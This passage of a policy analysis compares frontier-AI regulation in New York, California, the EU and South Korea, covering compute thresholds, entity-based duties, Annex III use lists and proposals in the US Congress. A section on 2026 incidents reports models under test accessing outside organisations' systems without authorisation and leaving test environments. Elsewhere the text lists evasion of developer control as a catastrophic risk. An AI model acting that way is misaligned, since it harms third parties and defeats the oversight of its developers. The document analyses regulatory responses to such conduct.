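New York's original bill combined the compute threshold with a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Under the amendment, whether a developer owes the additional duties depends on its revenue. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, Morrison Foerster expects this to make compliance in several states easier. Some differences remain, such as the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, which is 15 days in California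 and 72 hours in New York, according to a comparison on the legal news site Mondaq.

The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and normally send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from using their models internally. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must list a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. But these statements do not affect whether the Act applies, so a developer that described its model as a recipe generator would have the same duties as one that advertised it for every purpose.

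A developer with a frontier model and revenue of $400 million still has to report critical safety incidents and publish a shorter report. However, the civil penalties section mentions only large frontier developers, so the attorney general could not use it to fine a smaller developer that failed to report. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Injured people have no right to sue under the Act.

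New York has no equivalent of the one-third rule. A frontier developer is someone who has trained a frontier model and used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. On the most natural reading, the recruitment firm could fine-tune a frontier model without becoming a frontier developer, because its own training would use far fewer than 10^26 operations. The original developer remains responsible for its model but may know little about how others have modified it. Hochul acknowledged this in the signing statement, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). If an unaffiliated third party has modified the model, the developer may describe the limits of its knowledge in its incident report.

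South Korea places the duties on "AI business operators", which include both developers and companies that deploy AI. This makes it easier to apply the law to a company that has built a product on someone else's frontier model, but it leaves more room for dispute over whether that company or the model's developer should carry out the duties.

### A model covered in one country and not in another

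A company that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations has to notify the Commission and manage systemic risk in the EU, unless it can rebut the presumption. The same model has only half the computation needed to reach the threshold in California, New York or South Korea. This case is realistic, since Schwab and colleagues put the models of Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada below California's threshold, based on published estimates.

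Most countries have no comparable threshold. Schwab and colleagues examined the EU and nineteen countries that host no frontier developer, so their count excludes the United States and China. They found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals. Only 42 of these define general-purpose AI or something equivalent. Among the 20 that are legally binding, only five do:

- the EU AI Act;
- South Korea's Act;
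- the decree that implements it;
- an Australian online safety standard;
- a Brazilian resolution on the use of AI by courts.

The other fifteen binding instruments impose duties without defining the class of AI they apply to. Nearly half of the non-binding instruments, such as guidance and strategies, include a definition, though it matters less there.

Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one such definition; Peru, South Africa and Switzerland have none. In fifteen of the seventeen, a model is covered if it fits a written description, produces a certain kind of content, or both. The other two, the EU and South Korea, also use a capability trigger and allow an authority to designate a model. Canada and Taiwan define only generative AI, by what it produces. Such a definition would include a weak program that writes greeting cards, but could exclude a far more powerful model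 that controls machinery and generates no text or images.

The study is limited because the researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately, not at random, and took part of their definition from the EU AI Act. That borrowing makes it less surprising that the EU matched the definition most fully, but it does not explain why so few binding laws contain any definition. The researchers also found that economy-wide, binding duties on providers to assess these risks were in force only in the EU and South Korea. Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria had proposals for such duties but had not enacted them by the end of July 2026.

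A strict law in one place may still protect people elsewhere, though Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about this. One view is that a company can sell an identical model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, giving European customers full documentation and others the minimum. The other is that companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice will follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and making a separate version for each market would cost too much. Both views can be right about different duties. A retailer in Peru would benefit if the developer had trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons, but not from a technical file that only European customers receive.

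### Lists of harms in place of lists of uses

Compute thresholds avoid listing fields of use, but the duties that follow often depend on a list of harms. In New York, a catastrophic risk exists only if a model could contribute to the required number of casualties or amount of damage by doing one of the following:

- providing expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
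- acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

California's law, from which New York took much of its wording, has the same list.

The list leaves out some harms that a frontier model could plausibly cause. Suppose a criminal guides a model step by step through an attack on a port's computers that causes $2 billion in damage. The model did not help with a weapon or evade its user's control, and a human supervised it throughout. The attack seems to fall outside the definition, unless a court decides that a criminal's supervision does not count as meaningful oversight. The same attack would clearly fall within the definition if the model had carried it out alone. The definition also excludes AI-written propaganda that swings an election. It excludes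 a stock market crash too, because the Act does not treat lost share value as damage to property.

The Act does not require a New York developer to include these dangers in its risk framework, though the developer can assess them voluntarily and other laws still apply to the people who cause them. If a model turns out to be dangerous in a way nobody anticipated, the legislature would have to extend the list. From 2028, the new state office that receives incident reports must publish an annual report, in which it can recommend changes to the Act.

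The EU's definition of systemic risk is more open. It includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if the harm can spread at scale. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts prepared and the Commission received in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Code also lists other possible risks, including major accidents and disruption to critical sectors.

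Signatories must also carry out a structured search for risks beyond the four. They must consider what large-scale harm the model could cause, given its capabilities and likely uses, and take account of incidents involving similar models. If they identify another systemic risk, they must analyse it and decide whether it is acceptable, as they do for the named ones. A developer whose model proved unusually good at designing financial fraud could therefore not ignore the danger just because the Code does not name it. This is an advantage over New York's closed list. But the developer conducts the search, and it has some incentive not to look very hard. Outsiders can easily check whether it tested for help with biological weapons, but would find it much harder to tell whether it missed a danger that nobody had thought of.

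An unnamed danger must also be "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models. If less advanced models can design the same fraud, the developer could argue that the fraud is an ordinary risk and falls outside the systemic-risk duties.

The Code binds only the companies that sign it. Others have the same duties under the Act but must show the Commission by other means how they fulfil them. Schwab and colleagues point out that even signatories gain no legal presumption of compliance, because the Act reserves that for official harmonised standards, and none yet exists for general-purpose models. The 2026 amendment also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU. If a company that has not signed the Code overlooks an unnamed risk, the Code's search procedure would therefore not bind it, and it would argue with the Commission over what the Act's general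 definition means.

### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

The European Commission concedes in its guidelines that training compute is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. It chose this measure because compute combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number, which developers can estimate fairly easily. It also considered identifying general-purpose models by a list of capabilities, but decided that these models have too wide a range of uses for the list to be precise.

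Training computation becomes a less reliable proxy for ability as methods improve. Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same level of ability with fewer operations. A model can also solve harder problems by doing more computation while answering, which does not increase its training total. Orrick notes that developers can also leave out of that total the computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. A small company could therefore train its model on published text generated by a much larger model and report only the modest amount of computation it used itself.

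As a result, capable small models can remain below the threshold. The EU can designate them one at a time, but only after the Commission or its scientific panel notices them. A developer that stays well below 10^25 operations does not have to notify the Commission, so the Commission may first learn of a dangerous small model from news of an accident.

As computing power gets cheaper, the 10^25 threshold also covers more unremarkable models, and each of their providers has to comply or gather evidence for a rebuttal. The threshold is also inexact in practice, because the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations may have used slightly more than 10^25.

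The Commission can adjust the compute threshold or add benchmarks by delegated act. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which cites an internal note seen by MLex, a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, while new criteria for systemic risk had lower priority. That order is questionable, since a new threshold would be subject to the same errors within a few years. But benchmarks also have a weakness, since Wang and colleagues question how well scores predict real performance.

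Compute is more defensible as a reason to examine a model than as a measure of its danger. The EU uses it roughly this way, since a provider can rebut the presumption and the Commission can add models below the threshold. In California and New York, a compute threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside both laws even if its developer knows it is very dangerous.

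### The rejected job applicant

These duties would do little for the thirty-five people the furniture retailer rejected. A frontier developer could evaluate its model for months, guard it against theft and report every incident without ever checking how the model ranks applicants for shop assistant jobs. Even with an excellent safety framework in place, the model might still mark down applicants with foreign names.

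US definitions of catastrophic risk cover death, serious injury and damage to property, so they would exclude unfair rejection of job applicants even if a model produced a million biased rankings. The EU's definition of systemic risk is more promising because it mentions fundamental rights, as does the summary of systemic risks in the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model that ranked applicants for thousands of employers could spread a single bias across the whole labour market, which no human recruiter could do alone.

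Here too, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Much simpler CV filters can also discriminate, so a developer could argue that bias in hiring is not such a risk. A supporter could answer that the scale of the bias is new, and the Act's reference to a model's "reach" gives that answer some support. Even if the Commission agreed, the developer would assess bias across society as a whole. It would not have to tell any applicant that an AI system had ranked them, or explain the ranking.

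People who favour capability-based duties can accept this, since the Act applies those duties in addition to its rules on high-risk systems. They can also point out that a model's documentation helps firms that build hiring tools on the model. But the retailer has built nothing and may never have asked for the documentation. Its applicants would still need someone to recognise that the office assistant was being used for recruitment.

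## The view that the developer as a whole should be regulated

Duties based on capability apply to one model at a time, so somebody has to decide which model is at issue and whether it meets the test. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose placing the duties on the company that develops the models. A developer that spent enough on advanced AI would be responsible for all its risky work, including work on models it never sells.

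The proposal covers only frontier AI, the most advanced systems, which five to ten American firms were building at the time. It excludes narrow programs, such as those that process insurance claims, and leaves a smaller role for rules on models and uses.

### Risks that belong to no single model

American law regulates drugs mainly product by product and banks largely as institutions, with requirements that vary with a bank's size. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to the source of the risk. A drug maker's later actions rarely make a drug already in the pharmacy more dangerous, but one failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. They think a large AI developer resembles a bank, because its systems may serve hundreds of millions of people and constantly face new kinds of attack.

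Supporters of this view describe some dangers that tests of individual models would miss. A foreign government might steal an unpublished training method from a careless developer and use it to build powerful models. Or a developer might own one model that works well as an autonomous agent but lacks secret knowledge about pathogens, and a weaker model that has it. Each could pass a safety test alone, and the danger would come from using them together.

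A company-level rule also avoids some awkward questions about compute. If a model above the threshold discovers a way to train with much less compute, its developer could use that method to build a successor that stays below the threshold, and lawmakers using a compute rule would have to decide whether the successor counts. They could define dangerous capabilities directly instead, but that would give developers a reason not to look for them, much as some component makers in Colorado have a reason not to ask what their customers are building. A developer whose duties depended on its budget could not avoid those duties by choosing not to look.

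### The billion-dollar trigger

The paper's sample clause covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Research counts if its express or foreseeable aim is a model that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks and reason at least about as well as a typical person. The $1 billion figure is an illustration. Lawmakers could count spending on computing power alone, or combine a spending test with a compute threshold.

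The clause would not cover a bank that spent $1.2 billion on fraud detection software, because that software does one job. Nor would it cover the furniture retailer, which develops no AI. A large developer could not escape the clause by describing its assistant as an office tool, since coverage depends on what the company spends and what its research foreseeably aims at. The research criterion is still a test of purpose, but it is harder to avoid than the one in Article 3(12) of the AI Act, which relies on the provider's own documents.

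A developer might try to split its research among several subsidiaries so that none spent more than $1 billion. But Ball and Ramakrishnan seem right that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common control tests in banking regulation, and that the manoeuvre would be obvious among so few firms.

The sample clause works less well for a developer whose spending falls. Suppose a company spends $3 billion in 2026 and $600 million in 2027. The duties would apply to it throughout 2027, but they would end in January 2028 if it planned to stay below $1 billion, even if millions of people still used the model it trained in 2026. Lawmakers would need another rule to keep the company covered for as long as it supplied that model.

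### Company-wide duties and internal use

Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the choice of duties open and say they might disagree about the details. At a minimum, companies might have to disclose their riskiest activities, including training, safety testing and high-stakes internal uses of AI. A stricter law could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the most dangerous decisions. The strictest version they mention would resemble the supervision of nuclear power plants, with operating licences and continuous inspections.

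They work out the disclosure duty in most detail. A developer that has to report each new model it releases must first decide whether a retrained or recombined model counts as new. Under their alternative, the developer would report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in the models it was "training, storing, or deploying", and on how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would also disclose any major decision likely to add a lot of capability or a serious risk, whatever it called that decision.

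This duty would extend to a model with no customers. In one of the paper's examples, a developer uses a powerful model internally to make money on the financial markets. The developer has not sold or advertised the model, and Annex III does not list such trading. Part of the risk comes from the developer's staff, trading strategies and other models, so even a thorough test of the trading model might not reveal it. A company-level law would still apply, because the developer's spending had passed the threshold. It would also apply to an assistant that the developer sold without naming a purpose.

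### The intrusions of 2026

In 2026, models under test at several companies entered the systems of outside organisations. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic first reported unauthorised access by its models to three outside organisations, and in its September assessment it counted four incidents. On 18 September, Google said a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

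Part of the fault lay in how the developers ran the tests. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. An inspection of the company's testing procedures might reveal such an error even if an evaluation of the model's abilities did not.

The incidents therefore support Ball and Ramakrishnan's view that the developer as a whole should be regulated, but a spending trigger alone would not have prevented them. If the law had required only regular disclosure, the authorities would have learned of the intrusions afterwards. Preventing them would have required a specific duty to isolate test environments, and someone to check that companies complied.

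In a letter to US Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups cited the incidents and asked for binding standards set by the government. They also asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally.

### The AI Act's research exemption

Developers of the most capable models already have duties under the EU's AI Act, but the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers argue this exemption puts the tests beyond the Act's reach. The European Commission disagrees, and told Tech Policy Press that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the main training run.

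Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told the same publication that there was no clear consensus. He calls the Act "product legislation", built around placing products on the market and putting them into service, and an unreleased model fits neither concept well. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the Commission has the powers it needs. However, the strongest powers he lists are to restrict or recall models already "placed on the EU market". Stan reports that the Commission can also evaluate models before release, which gives the wider reading some support.

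Whether the exemption protects a developer may depend on what happens to the model. If the developer was testing a version already on sale, the exemption should not apply. If it released the model later, the Commission could argue that the developer had assessed the risks badly, and cite the intrusion as evidence. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter described a similar theory to Bloomberg, in which the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

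The Commission would have the weakest case against a developer that shut the model down and never released it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Tech Policy Press that providers can say they have shut down an unreleased model and are now using a different one. A law that applied to the developer as a whole would still cover any model it trained next.

Pandit suggests checking whether companies kept their promises under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, which commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents and to report cyber incidents. Such checks would bring the EU closer to regulating the developer's conduct, but only for companies that chose to sign.

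Soares writes that the Commission has admitted OpenAI did not submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software packages. If the Act did require that report, at least one duty applies to accidents during testing, despite the exemption.

### The Commission's inquiry

OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the Commission documents voluntarily. Its AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that such requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also asked whether the intrusions had affected organisations based in the EU,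 Stanciuc reports.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has few people for the technical work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July.

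### Three proposals in the US Congress

In late 2026, members of the US Congress put forward three proposals that would regulate the developers of frontier AI. None has become law.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, extends furthest into the company. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*), so even a model intended only for the developer's own use would need testing. The tests could still go wrong, as they did in the summer.

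Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. On that description, its central duty begins at release, so a model that never left the company would not need approval. In his 3 December announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff presents the bill as oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act grew out of a bill that somewhat resembled Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach. The July 2026 version set different requirements for developers of different sizes, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, measured size by revenue. It covered only frontier developers with gross revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy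 Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The threshold for large developers was $500 million, the news site ArcaMax reports. Trahan may have changed these figures in the revised bill.

Revenue and research spending tests can give opposite results. A new company that had spent $2 billion of investors' money on training, but had not yet sold anything, would fall under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause but outside the draft's revenue test. Spending is the better measure for risks that arise before release.

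Hashim and colleagues give a timetable only for the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt work, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the draft in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem.

Lawfare reports that the executive branch is also considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI. In the design it describes, the organisation's rules would bind every frontier developer, and developers could appeal its decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Someone would still have to decide which companies count as frontier developers.

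### Small developers with capable models

Suppose a company spends $150 million a year on AI and trains a model that is almost as good as the leading ones at breaking into computer networks. It then publishes the model's weights for anyone to download, and it cannot recall the copies. The company's spending is far below the $1 billion trigger for the new duties, so none of them apply.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread this widely, and that they have no "very good answer". If only a manageable number of smaller firms built such models, a second set of company duties might cover them. Limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without close international coordination. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about investing heavily to protect critical infrastructure. They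 also argue that the biggest developers would still need separate rules, because those developers' systems would pose new or greater risks.

Supporters of regulating the developer as a whole cite o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2024, as one argument against compute thresholds. It outperformed many larger models in mathematics and coding, although its training probably used too little compute to reach the usual thresholds. A company-level rule would cover o1-mini because OpenAI is a large developer, but it would not cover an equally capable model from a small developer, which could be a serious gap.

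Lawmakers could combine the spending trigger with a power to designate individual models, as the Commission can under the AI Act. However, a designation would come too late if many people had already downloaded the model.

### Duties that do not follow the use

Like capability-based duties, company-wide duties would not require a developer to find out how its assistant ranks the furniture retailer's applicants. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some uses need their own rules, but warn against making them too broad. They cite Texas's HB 1709, a bill legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect a person's access to a job. On their reading, an employer might have needed both just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm would determine who saw it.

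That is a good objection to the Texas bill but a weaker one to use-based rules in general. Colorado's law excludes advertising and requires no impact assessment, so an employer can comply without understanding how the developer trained the model.

Duties on the developer might still help the applicants indirectly. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss requiring developers to publish a model spec, a document that sets out how a model should behave in important situations. If the spec covered what the assistant should do when a manager asks for the best five of forty CVs, the retailer could compare that guidance with the list it received. But the spec would cover hiring only if the law required it or the developer thought hiring important enough to include.

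## The view that the lists should stay open-ended

Rules for developers would leave the gaps in the lists of regulated uses unfilled. Suppose a letting agent has forty applications for one flat and asks the office AI assistant for the best five. The request is almost the same as the furniture retailer's, but Annex III lists filtering job applications and does not clearly cover screening tenants. If tenant screening is unlisted, the letting agent cannot become a provider under Article 25 by using the assistant for it, and paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines could not make the assistant high-risk because of that use.

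Supporters of open-ended lists would keep the lists but let them grow, or add a clause for unlisted uses with similar effects. With a list, companies can know in advance whether they have duties. BSA, which opposes paragraph 12, welcomed the Commission's statements that Annex III is exhaustive and that only delegated acts can change it, because this gives companies certainty. A fixed list would provide just as much certainty, but it would gradually stop matching how people use AI.

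Adding uses to the list would not by itself help the retailer's rejected applicants, because hiring is already on it. It would help people such as the letting agent's applicants, whom an unlisted use can harm in much the same way.

### The Commission's power to add a use

*Article 7* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets the Commission add or modify a use in Annex III on two conditions. The systems must be intended for one of the eight areas already in the annex, and they must pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that from systems already listed.

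The Commission can therefore add another use to the employment area, but it cannot create a ninth area. Only the European Parliament and the Council can do that, by amending the Act. *Article 112* (European Commission edition) requires the Commission to report on the need for new or wider areas by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that.

The Commission can also remove a use if it no longer poses any significant risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection in EU law. Providers who agree with Abel Dantas that student grading might not belong on the list would have to satisfy both conditions.

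A third power concerns the Article 6(3) exemption for systems that play only a minor part in a listed use. The Commission may add or change the exemption's conditions if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that some Annex III systems pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition if such evidence shows that this is necessary to protect people. The Commission's draft guidelines mention only the power to add or change conditions, but the duty to delete them could matter more. If CV-summarising tools were causing good applicants to miss out on interviews, the Commission might have to delete the condition on preparatory tasks. Every provider relying on that condition would then lose its exemption, without any change to the list.

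### The first annual review

The European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), dated 20 May, was the first annual review of Annex III and proposed no change to the list. The Commission had consulted the member states, many of which saw no need for a change yet, and looked at reports of AI incidents. It had also received 547 responses to a public consultation, and about a fifth of the respondents suggested adding new areas, adding new uses or widening existing ones.

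The Commission requires "a demonstrable and comparable risk" before it adds a use to the list, and considers novelty or public concern insufficient. It decided to monitor several candidates, including tenant screening, debt collection, car and home insurance, and chatbots that offer companionship or mental support. Colorado's law already covers residential leases.

One reason for waiting was that the high-risk duties had not started, so nobody had experience with them. That is a fair reason not to rewrite existing entries, whose scope the guidelines had not yet explained, but a weaker reason to leave out tenant screening, because a biased ranking harms tenants whether or not the duties for hiring software have begun.

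The criteria also leave a lot of room for judgement. One member state asked the Commission to list systems that help authorities decide on permits, such as driving and firearms licences. The Commission found "scant evidence" that they belonged on the list. Seven weeks later, Parliament and the Council adopted the 2026 amendment, which warns about permit-scoring software, so they evidently took the danger more seriously than the Commission had.

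### An AI companion under Article 7

AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or emotional support, came up repeatedly in the consultation. Annex III already covers a companion designed to recognise emotions from biometric data, such as the sound of a user's voice. One marketed for a specific mental health condition would probably be a medical device. But a company might instead sell a text-only app to adults and teenagers as a friend to talk to.

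The app fails the first condition, because friendship belongs to none of the eight areas. The closest area is essential services, which covers both access to and enjoyment of those services. The Commission might argue that a chatbot for mental support is an essential private service, but it would have trouble extending that argument to an app sold for friendship.

If lawmakers created a suitable area, the Commission would have to assess the app's risk under the eleven criteria in Article 7(2).

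| Criterion | The companion app | Favours listing? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Friendship and emotional support, including for people in distress | Yes |
| Extent of use | Companions are spreading, according to the Commission | Yes |
| Data | Intimate conversations that may reveal health or sexual orientation | Yes |
| Autonomy and human override | Nobody checks the replies, though the user can ignore them | Partly |
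| Past harm or significant concerns | A member state and several stakeholders have raised concerns, but the Commission wants more evidence | Partly |
| Potential extent of harm | Severe for a user in crisis, and one fault could affect many users | Yes |
| Dependence on the outcome | Users can leave, unlike applicants who face an employer's software, though some may become attached | Mostly no |
| Vulnerability or imbalance of power | Some users are young, lonely or ill | Yes |
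| Reversibility | Harm to health never counts as easily reversible | Yes |
| Benefits | Company for people who have little of it | No |
| Existing EU law | Bans on manipulative AI, data protection law and rules for online platforms may reduce the risk | No, if they work |

The Act does not assign weights to the criteria. An entry would have a good chance of meeting the test if it were limited to companions for children or people in distress, but not if it covered every chatbot with a friendly manner.

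Even a successful addition to the list would miss many of the conversations that worry people. Article 7 requires that providers *intend* the systems for the area concerned, so the new entry would cover the companion app but not a general assistant whose maker describes it as help with office work, even if someone confides in it every night. Article 25 is unlikely to fill this gap, because it would have to treat a private user as a provider. An open-ended list therefore still needs a rule, such as paragraph 12, for products whose makers have not stated the listed purpose.

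### How long an addition would take

Tenant screening is a better test of how quickly the Commission can act, because it plausibly fits the existing area of essential services. The first review took a little over eleven months, from the start of the consultation on 6 June 2025 to the report. The Act sets no deadline for drafting a delegated act and consulting national experts, but six months is a reasonable guess for how long this takes. The 2026 amendment confirmed that Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and that either can extend this by another three.

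11 + 6 + 3 = 20 months, or 23 months with the extension

If the Commission opened a review in January 2027, tenant-screening software would become high-risk between about September and December 2028. Article 7 does not require the Commission to wait for an annual review, so an urgent addition could take nine to twelve months. It could be faster if Parliament and the Council both said early that they would not object.

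It is less clear when the Commission may start using this power. The Act confers it for five years from 1 August 2024, but artificialintelligenceact.eu lists Article 7 itself as applying from 2 December 2027, together with the duties for Annex III systems. If that is right, the Commission could prepare an addition now but not adopt it until that date. This would delay the high-risk duties for a new entry by a few months at most, since they could not apply before then.

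Covering the companion would take longer because it requires a new area, and therefore new legislation. The original Act took more than three years from proposal to publication, while the 2026 amendment took less than eight months from proposal to adoption. If the Commission proposed a new area in August 2028, when its report on areas is due, lawmakers might adopt it between spring 2029 and late 2031. Companies would then probably get some time to comply.

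The Commission can propose legislation before 2028, and lawmakers can act quickly when they want to. In its May report, the Commission identified a potential gap concerning AI that generates intimate images without consent. Parliament and the Council adopted a ban on such AI in July, although they were able to add it to a bill already under negotiation.

The Commission could act earlier than its first review suggests, at least within the eight existing areas, because the criteria for changing the lists include "significant concerns" about likely harm as well as past harm. Documented complaints can demonstrate such concerns. This partly answers critics' reasonable objection that lists change only after people have been hurt.

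### South Korea's room for additions by decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, lists high-impact fields, including student assessment in schools. In CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, the list ends with a clause for other areas that have "a significant impact" on human life, physical safety and basic rights, "as prescribed by Presidential Decree".

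This clause is more open than Article 7, because the government can add a whole new field without showing that its risk matches that of the fields already listed. The government could add AI companions if it thought their effects significant enough. The clause also keeps much of the certainty of a list, since a company has no duties under it until a decree names the company's field.

A decree can be issued quickly. South Korea's science ministry announced a draft of the first enforcement decree on 12 November 2025 and allowed 40 days for comments, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. The president signed it ten weeks later, on 21 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, and it took effect the next day. However, the ministry had done the drafting before those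 ten weeks and had to finish before the Act came into force. The government has also approved a revised decree after a partial amendment of the law, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act*.

A government that can easily add fields may still choose not to. *S. Korea* (Lee, 2025) describes a backlash against the draft decree, which critics thought was too narrow and paid too little attention to human rights. Some called the result "effectively unregulated", while others worried about Korean companies' competitiveness.

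The Korean duties are also lighter than the EU's, so adding a field burdens companies less. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists duties to give a meaningful explanation of the system's outcomes, have a plan to protect users, provide human oversight, and keep documentation. Companies need only "make efforts" to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they build the AI into a product.

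It is harder to tell who has these duties. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* finds "scant detail" on this in the Act, though the decree and official guidelines add more. The law firm Shin & Kim describes a deployer as someone who provides products or services using a developer's AI. A letting agent who privately ranks tenants with an AI assistant provides no AI product, so the agent may fall outside the duties even if the government adds housing to the list.

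### The US government's definition by effect

The US government has used a definition for its own agencies that applies to unlisted uses automatically. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which defined AI used by federal agencies as "high-impact" when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. It also listed uses that agencies had to presume were high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, but a use could meet the definition without being on that list.

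This test depends on what an agency does with a system. If staff at a public hospital used a general assistant to decide which patients to see first, that use could be high-impact regardless of how the vendor described the product. Nobody would have to show that the assistant's intended purpose had changed, or wait for an official to add an entry to the list. The memorandum did not cover private companies' own decisions, so it would not help the letting agent's applicants.

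Applying a similar clause to private companies would leave many of them unsure whether they were covered. Suppose the letting agent reads the assistant's ranking, calls eight applicants and chooses the one ranked fourth. People could disagree about whether the ranking was a principal basis for that choice. Colorado's dispute over "materially influence" shows how much can depend on a few words. An agency that misjudges whether it is covered can change its practice, but a company might also face a fine or a lawsuit.

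A list of presumed cases would settle how the law treats the most common uses. For other uses, lawmakers could let authorities order a company to comply but fine it only if it ignored the order. BSA has asked for a similar measure in the EU, a transition period in which authorities would not treat good-faith mistakes about the Article 6(3) exemption as circumvention. Limiting fines this way seems a reasonable concession for a clause that protects people from harmful uses not yet listed.

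### General law as a backstop

Supporters of lists can accept some delay if other laws protect people in the meantime. In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive may apply to an app designed to be addictive, whether or not it uses AI, and data protection law limits what a company can do with intimate conversations. The European Commission relied partly on such laws when it decided to keep AI companions under observation. Under Article 7, the Commission must consider these laws, but it cannot count a victim's right to claim damages as a form of redress.

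In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries without needing a list of AI uses. If a company advertised an AI companion as safe for teenagers when it was not, the FTC could investigate without first deciding whether companionship is a regulated field. But this power does not require companies to have their products assessed before selling them, and an order against one company would not make its competitors test their products.

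Laws of this kind are mostly enforced after harm has occurred. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied address what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what it can do, "so enforcement waits on harm". Four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates that predated general-purpose AI.

Some general laws do require precautions, but they also limit what they cover. The EU's Digital Services Act makes very large online platforms assess and reduce systemic risks, but that duty would not apply to a small companion app. Coverage under medical device law depends partly on what the maker intends the product to do. A chatbot sold to treat depression faces strict controls, but a company can present much the same chatbot as a wellbeing tool. A general assistant that gives medical advice could escape in the same way.

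Complaints under general law can at least supply evidence for changing the list. Article 7 lets the Commission consider documented allegations made to national authorities, as well as other reports. Complaints about biased tenant rankings could help the Commission justify a new entry, if the tenants found out how the letting agent had chosen.

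## Evidence on avoidance and on the cost of wider coverage

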